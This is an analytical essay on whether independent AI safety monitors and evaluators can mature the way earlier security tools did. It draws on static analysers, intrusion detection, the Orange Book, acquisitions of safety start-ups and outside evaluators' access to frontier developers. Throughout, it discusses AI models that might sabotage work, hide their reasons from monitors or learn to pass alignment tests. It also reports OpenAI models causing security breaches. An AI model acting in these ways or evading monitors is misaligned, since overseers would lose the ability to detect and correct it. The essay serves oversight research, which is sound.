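By November 2003 Astrée could prove the Airbus A340's main flight-control software free of run-time errors, with no false alarms, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The researchers then extended it to the A380's software, which Airbus analysed shortly before the plane's first flight in April 2005.

Airbus's own engineers later ran Astrée on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Delmas and Souyris report in *Astrée* that the first run raised 467 alarms. Some came from a function that made Astrée's estimated ranges about 200 times wider. When the program used the function again on the result, the range grew beyond the largest number the computer could store. No available setting could fix this, so Airbus sent the makers a small extract of the code. The makers found that Astrée was widening its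 estimates too often and delivered a new version with an extra setting, which reduced the total to 327 alarms.

An Airbus engineer fixed the next problem without help from Astrée's makers. Astrée had flagged a possible division by zero in a function that looked up values in a table, but the engineer could see that the divisor was always the difference between two neighbouring entries, which was never zero. After the engineer added hints that made Astrée analyse each position in the table separately, 11 alarms were left. At least one of these, another possible division by zero, was genuine. The engineers eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

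These steps are unusually good evidence that use caused the improvement, since each fall in the count followed a known change. But Astrée analysed the software before the aircraft flew, so it was not in live use as an AI monitor would be. Airbus contributed real code, a strict standard and engineers who could explain why an alarm was false. Blanchet and colleagues improved the tool without ever seeing the high-level specification from which Airbus's software had generated most of the code.

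Delmas and Souyris think this kind of tool needs a "one-to-one customer-supplier relationship". The customer has to reveal how its programs work and supply representative examples, and the supplier has to keep adapting the tool, because any change to a program can bring the false alarms back. Astrée's makers remained independent of Airbus. In December 2009 the German company AbsInt began selling the analyser under licence. Kästner's *Abstract Interpretation in Industry Experience and Lessons Learned* (2023) covers how it was adapted for industry.

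Later researchers regard Astrée as proof that an analyser can catch every error of a given kind without overwhelming its users with false alarms. *AstréeA* makes this argument, and *INS*, a project description from the French research funding agency ANR, adds the condition that makers must specialise the analyser for one class of programs. The method soon reached its limits on a harder class, programs that run several tasks at once. Researchers again concentrated on one large industrial program and removed the causes of false alarms one by one, but *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* reports that they still had 2,136 alarms in 2012. Some came from linked lists, a way of storing data for which the analyser did not yet have a suitable technique. Working with a demanding partner could show the researchers such weaknesses, but they still had to develop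 the missing techniques themselves.

### Detectors that stayed in papers

Research on intrusion detection went differently, because most researchers had no working network to run their detectors on. In 1998 and 1999 the US defence research agency DARPA paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to test detectors on common data. Real traffic would have exposed private communications, so the laboratory generated artificial traffic modelled on that of an Air Force base and added attacks. Researchers kept using the recordings for years because very little other public traffic had labelled attacks.

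The security researcher John McHugh's detailed critique *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) raised a main objection that Lincoln Laboratory had not shown that its artificial traffic would cause false alarms as often as real traffic does. Real networks carry a lot of malformed data from faulty but harmless software. A detector's false-alarm count on the artificial data was therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a working network. McHugh also questioned whether the mix of attacks resembled what a real site would face.

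In 2003 Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found a more specific flaw in the 1999 data. Many of the attack packets had values in one routine field that never appeared in the harmless training traffic. A detector could do well by flagging those values, but they were an accident of the simulation, so flagging them would not help on any other network. Tests of AI monitors could have the same flaw if the failures that researchers plant in an agent's records differ from the rest of the records in style, length or formatting.

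Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why researchers had published so many detectors based on machine learning while network operators used so few. They focused mainly on anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. Part of their explanation was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding something new. Paxson's earlier talk *Considerations and Pitfalls* credits Sommer with a version of this point. Much of classical machine learning deals with common cases in which mistakes do little harm, whereas an intrusion detector has to find outliers, and its mistakes either let an attacker in or waste an analyst's time.

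Sommer and Paxson gave several other reasons. Normal traffic varies so much, even on a single network, that harmless activity often looks unusual. An anomaly detector may flag odd activity without showing the operator what it means or whether it breaks the site's rules. Good public data was scarce, so researchers could not evaluate their detectors properly. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to aim at a narrow, well-defined threat and to find out both how high a detector scores and why it works.

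The lack of live use and the state of the science both held these detectors back. Access to real networks would have given researchers better data and made them explain their alarms to operators. But even with perfect access, mistakes would have had serious consequences and normal traffic would have varied widely. Most alarms would probably have been false, because attacks are rare. Machine learning has since become common in security research, but researchers still warn that biased data and hidden assumptions can make its results unreliable.

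Paxson's own detector, Bro (renamed Zeek in 2018), developed in the opposite way. He began writing it in 1995 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which was using it to monitor its internet connection by 1996, two years before he published the main paper. Its core turns raw traffic into a neutral list of events, such as a connection opening. Separate scripts determine which events deserve an alarm. Each site's staff can write their own scripts, so Bro's developers didn't have to learn every site's rules.

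Running the detector on a live connection also showed Paxson what harmless traffic looks like. For example, he described computers whose faulty software acknowledged receiving data that nobody had sent. A detector that treated every oddity like this as an attack would have been unusable.

Bro outlasted most anomaly detectors, but they differed in more than live use. Bro mostly looked for activity that people had specified in advance, which is easier than learning what is normal. Its author and first users also worked at the same laboratory, so it began much like a frontier developer's in-house monitor. But universities and other laboratories could also run Bro's code, change it and report problems, which outsiders can't do with most in-house monitors.

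### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI safety tools differ from both kinds of security tool in ways that affect how much their makers can learn from users.

| | Static analysers | Intrusion detectors | Monitors and probes on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible users | Thousands of organisations that write software | Almost any organisation with a network | A few developers |
| What the tool reads | Program code | Traffic and system records | Inputs, outputs and actions, or the model's internal activity |
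| How people check an alarm | They read the code | They investigate the computer and its users | They read the record, which may not show why the model acted |
| Does the target try to evade it? | Rarely | Yes | Attackers do, and some models might |

The clearest difference between Coverity and an independent maker of AI safety tools is the number of possible customers. Coverity had more than 400 customers when Chou, Chelf and colleagues described its early years in *A couple billion lines of code later*, and about 700 by December 2009. If it lost a sale because its tool did not work with a customer's software, it could learn from the failure and try another company. An independent maker that wants to monitor frontier developers' internal research has only a few companies to approach, so a single refusal could deprive it of a large share of the experience it needs. Apollo is in a better position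 with Watcher, which any business can install.

Secrecy need not prevent outsiders from improving safety tools for frontier models. Coverity's customers almost never handed over their source code, even under confidentiality agreements. Its engineers typed out faulty fragments from memory or listened to someone reading code over the telephone. Coverity could still improve its tool because customers ran it on their own machines, where it could read all their code. A frontier developer could run an outside monitor inside its own systems and return short, edited examples of the monitor's mistakes, much as Airbus sent extracts to Astrée's makers. This would be harder with probes because they need access to the model's internals.

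The results from Coverity and Astrée were also easier to check, an advantage that no contract can provide. A competent programmer can usually check a reported error by reading the code, and Astrée's developers had a program that had run for ten years without such errors. No frontier model has a comparable record. Reviewers can label agent records by hand, but if a model hides its reasons, they may label sabotage as an honest mistake. Intrusion detection is therefore a better guide to AI monitors than code analysis, and its history is less encouraging.

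Frontier developers also resemble Google and Facebook more than Airbus. Airbus needed a tool that ordinary engineers could use and relied on outside specialists to improve it, while Google and Facebook could employ such specialists themselves. Google put what it had learned from FindBugs into its own platform, and Facebook bought Infer's maker. If frontier developers do the same, their use of outside tools could lead to better in-house safety tools without improving independent ones. Government security ratings and the way customers buy security products also affected which outside tools survived.

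Most of this history comes from people whose tools succeeded. Companies that won customers and still failed had little reason to write papers about it, so nobody can tell from these accounts how often live use makes a tool mature. Sadowski and colleagues note that many attempts to introduce static analysis at software organisations fail. Their account of FindBugs is one of the few that give figures for such a failure, and they published it after Tricorder succeeded.

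## Why developers build, buy or acquire safety tools

A frontier developer that wants a safety tool can build it, license it from an outside maker, hire the maker's staff or buy the company. Google and Facebook ended up owning the code analysers they relied on, and frontier developers have mostly built their own monitors. How an independent maker can respond depends on the developer's reasons. Low measured error rates might persuade a developer that doubts whether outside tools work, but not one that refuses to let outside software read its customers' data.

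### What a developer weighs

Suppose a vendor offers a developer a monitor for the developer's coding agents. To judge an agent's action, the monitor has to read the customer's code and the instructions that led to the action. The developer must either send this material to the vendor's servers or install the vendor's software on its own servers. There are several reasons not to do either, but developers have said little publicly about most of them.

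| Consideration | Problem with an outside tool | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| User data and model internals | The tool reads customers' private work, and a probe also reads the model's internal activity | Stated about outside assessors, inferred for tools |
| Security review | Staff must check the software, then check it again after every update | Inferred |
| Fit with private systems | The vendor has never seen the developer's log formats or internal agents | Inferred, with a hint from one vendor |
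| Delay and cost per query | Each check adds time and a fee | Inferred |
| The vendor's survival | A start-up can close or sell itself to a rival developer | Inferred |
| Legal exposure | An outsider may know what went wrong and when | Inferred |
| An in-house rival | The developer's engineers could build something similar | Inferred from what developers do |

The developers' statements about confidentiality concern people rather than software. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, says OpenAI defended cuts to outside auditors' reports as a way to protect confidential information. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure environment on the company's premises. A developer this careful with visiting researchers would probably be at least as wary of a program that reads all its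 traffic.

A tool's fit with a developer's own systems may also matter, judging by the sale of Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the sale would give them access to research on OpenAI's models and the systems that run them. They also planned to build their technology into those models and systems, which is hard to do from outside.

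Running a large number of checks can also make building cheaper than buying. Suppose a monitor costs $10 million to build, and a vendor charges a tenth of a cent more per check than the developer would spend running its own. The developer recovers the $10 million after 10 billion checks, which takes ten days at a billion checks a day. A business that runs 100,000 checks a day would need about 270 years. These figures are illustrative, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. A vendor could avoid the problem by charging a fixed annual fee, although the developer would then compare the fee with the salaries of a small team.

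Legal exposure is harder to assess. A court can demand records from an in-house monitor as well as from an outside tool. But an outside tool may add a second company that knows what the records contain and has its own lawyers and its own reputation to protect. A developer might see that as a liability, while the public might see it as the main benefit of using an outside tool.

A vendor also struggles to prove a tool's value without revealing how it works. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962 that a buyer can't value information without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. A developer's engineers who spend a month testing an outside monitor will learn a lot about which cases it catches and how. If the monitor is mainly a set of instructions to a language model, they could probably reproduce much of it. A contract can forbid copying, but the vendor would have trouble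 detecting a copy that runs only on the developer's private systems.

### Few buyers, and quality they cannot see

Independent toolmakers have little bargaining power because there are so few frontier developers to sell to, and each customer could become a competitor. A large customer could demand a low price, exclusive features or silence about what the tool finds. Refusing would be hard, because losing that customer could mean losing most of the toolmaker's income.

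Buyers also have trouble telling a good monitor from a bad one. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how this problem can drive good products out of a market. The security researcher Ross Anderson applied Akerlof's "market for lemons" argument to computer security in 2001.

Suppose half the monitors on sale would save a developer $2 million a year and the other half would save nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $1 million a year. If a good monitor costs $1.5 million a year to supply and a useless one costs $100,000, the makers of good monitors lose money and leave. Eventually buyers realise that only useless monitors remain, and they stop buying.

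Buyers would learn less from a free trial of a safety monitor than from trials of many other products. A month on live traffic would show a developer how often the monitor raises false alarms, how much it slows the agents down and what it costs, but would reveal little about missed sabotage, which may leave no visible sign. Buyers will therefore tend to choose monitors that are cheap and raise few false alarms, and makers will improve the qualities buyers can observe.

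A guarantee wouldn't help much either. A maker could promise to pay for every harmful action its monitor missed, but it would owe money only for misses that somebody discovered. The damage from one serious incident could also exceed everything a start-up owns.

Akerlof assumes that the seller knows the product's quality. The seller of a monitor for rare sabotage may not know how well it works, because nobody can count misses that go unnoticed. A developer that builds its own monitor has the same problem, but it can inspect the design, choose the tests and direct the improvements. Akerlof's lemons argument therefore explains part of the preference for in-house monitors, but it doesn't show that those monitors are better.

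Developers seem more willing to buy a safety product when they can check its results themselves. The company Gray Swan organises attacks on AI models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. It says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform, according to New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026), a ranking of start-ups by a seller of market research. A developer can confirm that an attack works by repeating it, without having to trust the company that found it. Gray Swan also doesn't need access to customers' conversations. But a failure to find an attack may mean either that the model is robust or that the attackers weren't good enough.

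Even a monitor of known quality might not sell, because some of its benefits go to people who don't pay for it. Suppose that each year a monitor costs $40 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which $30 million would fall on the developer and $70 million on everyone else. Buying it would be worthwhile for society but lose the developer $10 million a year. The same is true of a monitor the developer builds itself, so this explains why companies may spend too little on safety, but not why they avoid outside tools.

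BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, accepts that markets price safety badly but still urges people to found safety companies. It argues that paying customers correct a company's mistakes. A research group can continue for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers of a theory, whereas a company with a useless product runs out of money. BlueDot Impact also points out that most AI deployment happens outside frontier developers, so a company can learn from customers elsewhere.

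This is a good argument for products whose failures customers notice, but satisfied customers are no evidence that a monitor catches rare sabotage.

### When a developer acquires the maker

Acquiring the vendor can bring an outside tool into a developer's systems faster than licensing it, because acquisition removes most objections about confidentiality and the vendor's survival. But the tool is then no longer independent, and the developer may have wanted the vendor's staff or a product to sell.

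Promptfoo was already popular when OpenAI bought it. The company was founded in 2024, and its open-source software attacks an AI application during development to find weaknesses, such as a way to make it leak private data. Webster and D'Angelo reported that by March 2026 more than 350,000 developers had used the software, 130,000 were active each month, and teams at more than a quarter of the 500 largest US companies used it. The company had a staff of 23. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* puts its reported value at $86 million after a funding round in July 2025.

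OpenAI (2026) announced the agreement on March 9 and gave commercial reasons for it. It planned to put Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that build and run AI agents. Those businesses could then test their agents for security problems and keep records for regulators. The announcement concerns customers' agents and does not mention OpenAI's own unreleased models. The deal is therefore good evidence that OpenAI wanted a testing product to sell, but weak evidence that it wanted an outside tool for its own safety work.

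Promptfoo is also evidence that ordinary users can help a tool mature. It gained its customers before any frontier developer owned it, and developers told its founders, in effect, what was stopping them from releasing AI products. Like Inspect, though, it is a testing tool whose results users can check for themselves, and its user numbers don't measure how many weaknesses it misses.

Both companies promised to continue the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo added that the software would keep supporting other providers' models and that existing customers would keep their service. An open-source licence lets users keep and modify the code they already have, so OpenAI couldn't take it away. But the licence doesn't require OpenAI to add its best new tests to the public version, or to support a rival's new model as quickly as its own. A business using Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models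 with Anthropic's would have reason to check whether OpenAI does both.

Anthropic's deal with Humanloop was much worse for the tool's users. Humanloop sold a platform on which businesses developed and evaluated AI applications. Anthropic hired its three founders and several engineers and researchers, according to *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025). An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had not acquired Humanloop's assets or intellectual property (Tech.co, *Anthropic Acquires Humanloop, Bids to Strengthen Enterprise Strategy*). Humanloop (2025), however, called the deal an acquisition when it told customers on August 13 that the platform would close on September 8. Customers had 26 days to export their data before permanently losing access to it.

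Anthropic hired Humanloop's staff for their experience with AI tooling and evaluation. Von Hippel's idea of sticky information, which is hard to transfer, helps to explain why a developer might hire a tool's makers without acquiring the tool. Much of what the makers have learned from customers is in their heads, and hiring them transfers it more easily than a contract could. But the lessons then stay with one developer, and Humanloop's other customers lost a product that their use had helped to improve.

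Goodfire, the interpretability company, stayed independent. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in summer 2026 about a possible acquisition or partnership, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. It adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

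OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion. According to Mowshowitz's account of the reporting, Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. OpenAI got a partnership instead, and Goodfire's researchers are now due to work on OpenAI's training runs.

OpenAI had its own interpretability researchers, yet it looked outside when an incident raised questions it urgently wanted to answer. This suggests that developers don't always prefer tools they have built themselves. The case also shows how valuable independence can be to a toolmaker, since Goodfire would have had difficulty working for OpenAI's competitors as an OpenAI subsidiary, including Anthropic, one of Goodfire's own backers.

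OpenAI may also have been looking for security auditors. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports early talks about buying Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. If developers buy the firms best able to check AI systems, fewer qualified outsiders will be left just as governments start to ask for them.

Other buyers don't have the same conflict. In 2025 three established security companies bought start-ups that protect AI applications while they run: Check Point bought Lakera, F5 bought CalypsoAI and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI. None of the buyers is a frontier developer, so the products remained independent. The buyers also have many business customers and good reason to support models from several developers, which could give the tools far more production use than the start-ups could have arranged.

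New Market Pitch interprets these purchases as a sign that such tools are becoming features of larger security products. A customer who gets a monitor as part of a bundle may never compare it with the alternatives, and the vendor's published figures may cover only the bundle. The sales are evidence of demand, but not that the monitors catch more attacks than before.

### The government as customer

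BlueDot Impact argues that once companies can buy a safety product, governments can require them to use it. The US government tried something similar with secure operating systems.

By 1970 the US military wanted computers that people with different security clearances could use at the same time. A classified study, the Ware Report, concluded that existing technology couldn't protect secret data on a machine that was also open to users without clearance. A 1972 report proposed solving this with a reference monitor, a mechanism that would check every attempt to access information, resist tampering and be small enough to analyse completely. The report estimated that not having secure systems cost $100 million a year.

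In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) finds it surprising that the 1972 report does not discuss the commercial computer industry. The report assumed that the government would finish the research and ask for bids, and that capable suppliers would respond. Some senior Air Force officials thought instead that industry would solve any problem worth solving. Partly because of their views, the Air Force never fully funded its most ambitious project, which collapsed in 1976.

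In the late 1970s the Department of Defense changed its approach. It would publish security criteria, computer companies would design products to meet them, and government evaluators would rate the results. The criteria came out in August 1983 and became known as the Orange Book. They had four main steps:

- Class C2 required a system to control and record each user's access to files, but left users free to share their own files.
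- Class B1 added security labels, such as "secret", and rules that users couldn't override.
- Classes B2 and B3 required a more carefully structured system.
- Class A1 also required formal verification of the design.

The officials in charge expected companies to start at C2, move on to B1, which they called "training wheels", and then build the highly secure systems that the military needed. They also expected ordinary businesses to want the labels, which would have given the companies a much larger market.

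Companies soon found that they couldn't predict their ratings. A 1982 draft had listed real products as examples for each class, and officials removed the examples before publication. The draft gave RACF, IBM's access-control software, as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 it received only a C1. Lipner says discussion at the time centred on RACF's failure to keep data from deleted files out of new ones. IBM's engineers thought the fix would slow the system too much, although a competing product included it and earned a C2.

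Other disputes arose because the evaluators had not written the criteria. Companies and evaluators argued over basic terms in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents even for the lower classes, so companies hired people to write them, though the companies' own engineers didn't use them.

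### Digital's secure VAX

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, aimed for an A1 rating with a security kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel was a layer of software that could run several ordinary operating systems on one machine while keeping their data separate. It worked well enough for Digital's engineers to do much of their development on it. Digital cancelled it in 1990, before it went on sale.

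Lipner, who led the project, says the reason was an insufficient market. Smith (1998), a security engineer writing on the Firewall Wizards mailing list, recalled rising costs, growing evaluation demands and an expectation that export approval would be difficult. These explanations are compatible, since export limits reduced the number of possible customers and higher costs increased the number Digital needed.

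Digital's experience was typical. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had been rated B2 or above. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then stopped marketing it and gave it to a security consultancy. The government had described the systems it wanted in great detail but had not committed to buying them, and its own agencies mostly bought ordinary ones.

The highest classes also made computers harder to use. In an experiment with military email, the Naval Research Laboratory found that a system built on the standard security model was almost unusable. Designers could make such a system practical by exempting trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the security guarantee. By 1990 it was also clear that commercial customers didn't want the labels. A few years of ordinary use might have revealed these problems before the government based its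 ratings on the model.

Officials then turned to the easier goal of "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Completed evaluations, including repeat evaluations of the same product, rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994. Most large companies submitted their standard operating systems, so agencies could hardly avoid buying a C2 product. But no company started work on a new system designed to meet B2 or above.

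Lipner considers the programme a failure if its purpose was to produce many highly secure systems. He sees a stronger case that it raised the minimum, since access controls like those in C2 are now common, though he leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and products with official ratings proved no more resistant to attack than others. The evaluators had mostly examined features and documents, while attackers looked for mistakes in the code.

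Government demand did produce some high-security systems when an agency had a particular job for them. Secure Computing Corporation, Smith's employer, designed LOCK to exceed the A1 requirements. Cryptosmith's *LOCK* calls the system modestly successful, with a couple of dozen in military command centres. Later products such as the Sidewinder firewall used its main technique, which makes access depend on the program a person is running. Makers of an AI monitor might likewise gain more from one agency using it daily than from a general standard that mentions monitors.

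### The demand created in 2026

Three newer arrangements oblige or encourage frontier developers to seek outside judgement, but none requires them to run an independent tool on live systems.

| Arrangement | What developers must obtain | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | An outside opinion |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | An outside opinion |
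| EU code of practice | Tests of the highest-risk models by outside evaluators, with exceptions | Outside testing |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and could still cover monitors.

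OpenAI says that its embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. Apollo's part of the assessments is a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If such assessments are enough, a developer can comply with the Accord without using any outside monitor on customer traffic.

Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law of its kind. Annual audits give auditors repeat business and a reason to invest in better methods. But auditors could do much of the work by reading documents and interviewing staff, as the Orange Book's evaluators did.

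The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to creating demand for tools. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm, unless the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The code also provides for outside evaluators to have free access to models after release. Evaluators need tests and software to run them, so the code should bring makers of evaluations more work. But access to a released model doesn't let evaluators see what its customers are doing with it.

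Auditors could still buy monitors. An audit firm that works for several developers would want one tool that runs on all their records, and it could apply the tool to stored trajectories without slowing anyone's agents. If contracts allowed the auditor to share what it found, the tool's maker would learn about false alarms and unfamiliar log formats from several frontier developers at once. The maker would learn less about the delay a monitor adds, and nothing about how staff respond to an alarm while an agent is still working.

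A government that wanted safety tools used in production could require developers to report their monitors' error rates on real traffic. An outsider would plant harmful cases to check how many the monitors miss. Such a rule would measure results, which the Orange Book largely failed to do. But developers could comply by using their own monitors, and most of them probably would.

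## What outside evaluators are allowed to see, run and publish

Outsiders who can't get a tool into a developer's production systems may still gain access to the company as evaluators. In 2025, evaluators often had about a week with a nearly finished model. By late 2026, some had desks at a developer and could read its internal records. Whether this access helps a tool mature depends on what the evaluators may run, what they learn about their mistakes, and what they can take with them when they leave.

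### Short tests of nearly finished models

In 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their findings as a preliminary and partial assessment of the model at one point in time. Other evaluators worked under similar limits. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests of an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and a near-final checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of GPT-5.4. In survey answers from July 2025, published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch.

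Time was often the tightest limit on outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but rarely have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

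Longer tests have drawbacks too. The developer has to assign staff to supervise them, and it may have to delay a release. The model may also change so much during those 20 days that the results no longer describe the version that customers get.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Apollo Research argued that no test of the finished model could have revealed the problem, even with more time, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

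### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which combine what evaluators can do with a model and what the developer tells them about it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Examples of what they learn | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it inputs and read its outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning | Topics left out of the training data, a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
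| AL2 | Also see some of its internal activity and train it further on their own data | Error rates of the safeguards, methods behind internal tests | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Read and change its internal activity, and test its safety filters separately | Full reports of internal tests, data used for safety training | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

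The EU code asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues match their access level AL1 to the code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. On this reading, a developer can meet the "best practice" standard with AL1 access, which doesn't let evaluators examine the model's internals.

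The access level determines which tools an outsider can use. AL1 is enough for most tests of what a model can do. Reading the model's internal activity with a probe requires at least AL2, and changing a feature to see whether the model behaves differently requires AL3.

None of the levels includes customers' conversations or the records of a developer's own agents. An evaluator with AL3 could therefore train an excellent probe on its own examples without learning how often it would flag harmless requests from real customers. AL2 does include the error rates of the developer's monitors, so an independent tool maker would at least know what it has to beat.

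Developers have real security concerns about the higher levels of access. An outsider who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can sometimes work out the model's size and parts of its design. Leaked details of how an evaluator got past a safeguard would help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, though this is also the main way an independent tool would improve.

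Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. Evaluators could work through a restricted connection, so that the model never leaves the developer's servers, or visit the company and use temporary accounts that log their actions. But the staff who know how to set this up may be busy. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed two notable security incidents from that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models.

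### What METR found in Anthropic's private evidence

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its current models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for this review. METR (2026) then reviewed a section of the February 2026 risk report on the danger of models automating AI research. It published an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it explained the differences between the two reviews in an appendix.

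METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, dealt with several companies. Apollo Research cites it for the point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on its models. For example, an evaluator with access only to the model can't find out whether the company's monitors cover every place where it uses the model.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on October 20, assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR was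 not public. Most important for monitoring tools, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A second case, from November, concerned how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public report in August stated that AI was making the research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

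In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In both cases, reading evidence that Anthropic had withheld led METR to a less reassuring view than the public report supported. METR didn't need a better tool for this. The October examples would be valuable to anyone who builds monitors because they showed where a working monitor fell short, but toolmakers other than METR could not see them.

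Anthropic told METR that it had redacted the November assessment of its research speed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen all the evidence remained uncertain how to interpret it.

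That uncertainty supports an objection from the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't yet make structured safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. For example, a company may report good results on alignment tests when its training has simply taught the model to do well on them. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because the field can't develop standards if it has to trust private judgements.

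Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, proposing that developers state their safety claims explicitly and that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This would give developers a reason to make claims that someone can check. Cotra's proposal would do more to improve tools, though, because a failure known only to one evaluator and one developer can improve only their methods.

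Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading how much trust such work deserves. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and think the top two aren't feasible yet. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They therefore want auditors to combine periodic reviews with continuous automated monitoring, which would require tools that run on the developer's systems.

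### The terms inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to see this material, so that they understand its systems about as well as it does, and to publish their reasoned conclusions.

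METR's six-person team at Anthropic can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, Akinai (2026) reports on a Japanese news site. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace and kept the right to require some redactions. But the company can't veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

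OpenAI's arrangements are narrower and have end dates. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether OpenAI's models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Transluce has six weeks, over Christmas and the New Year, to assess OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar problems.

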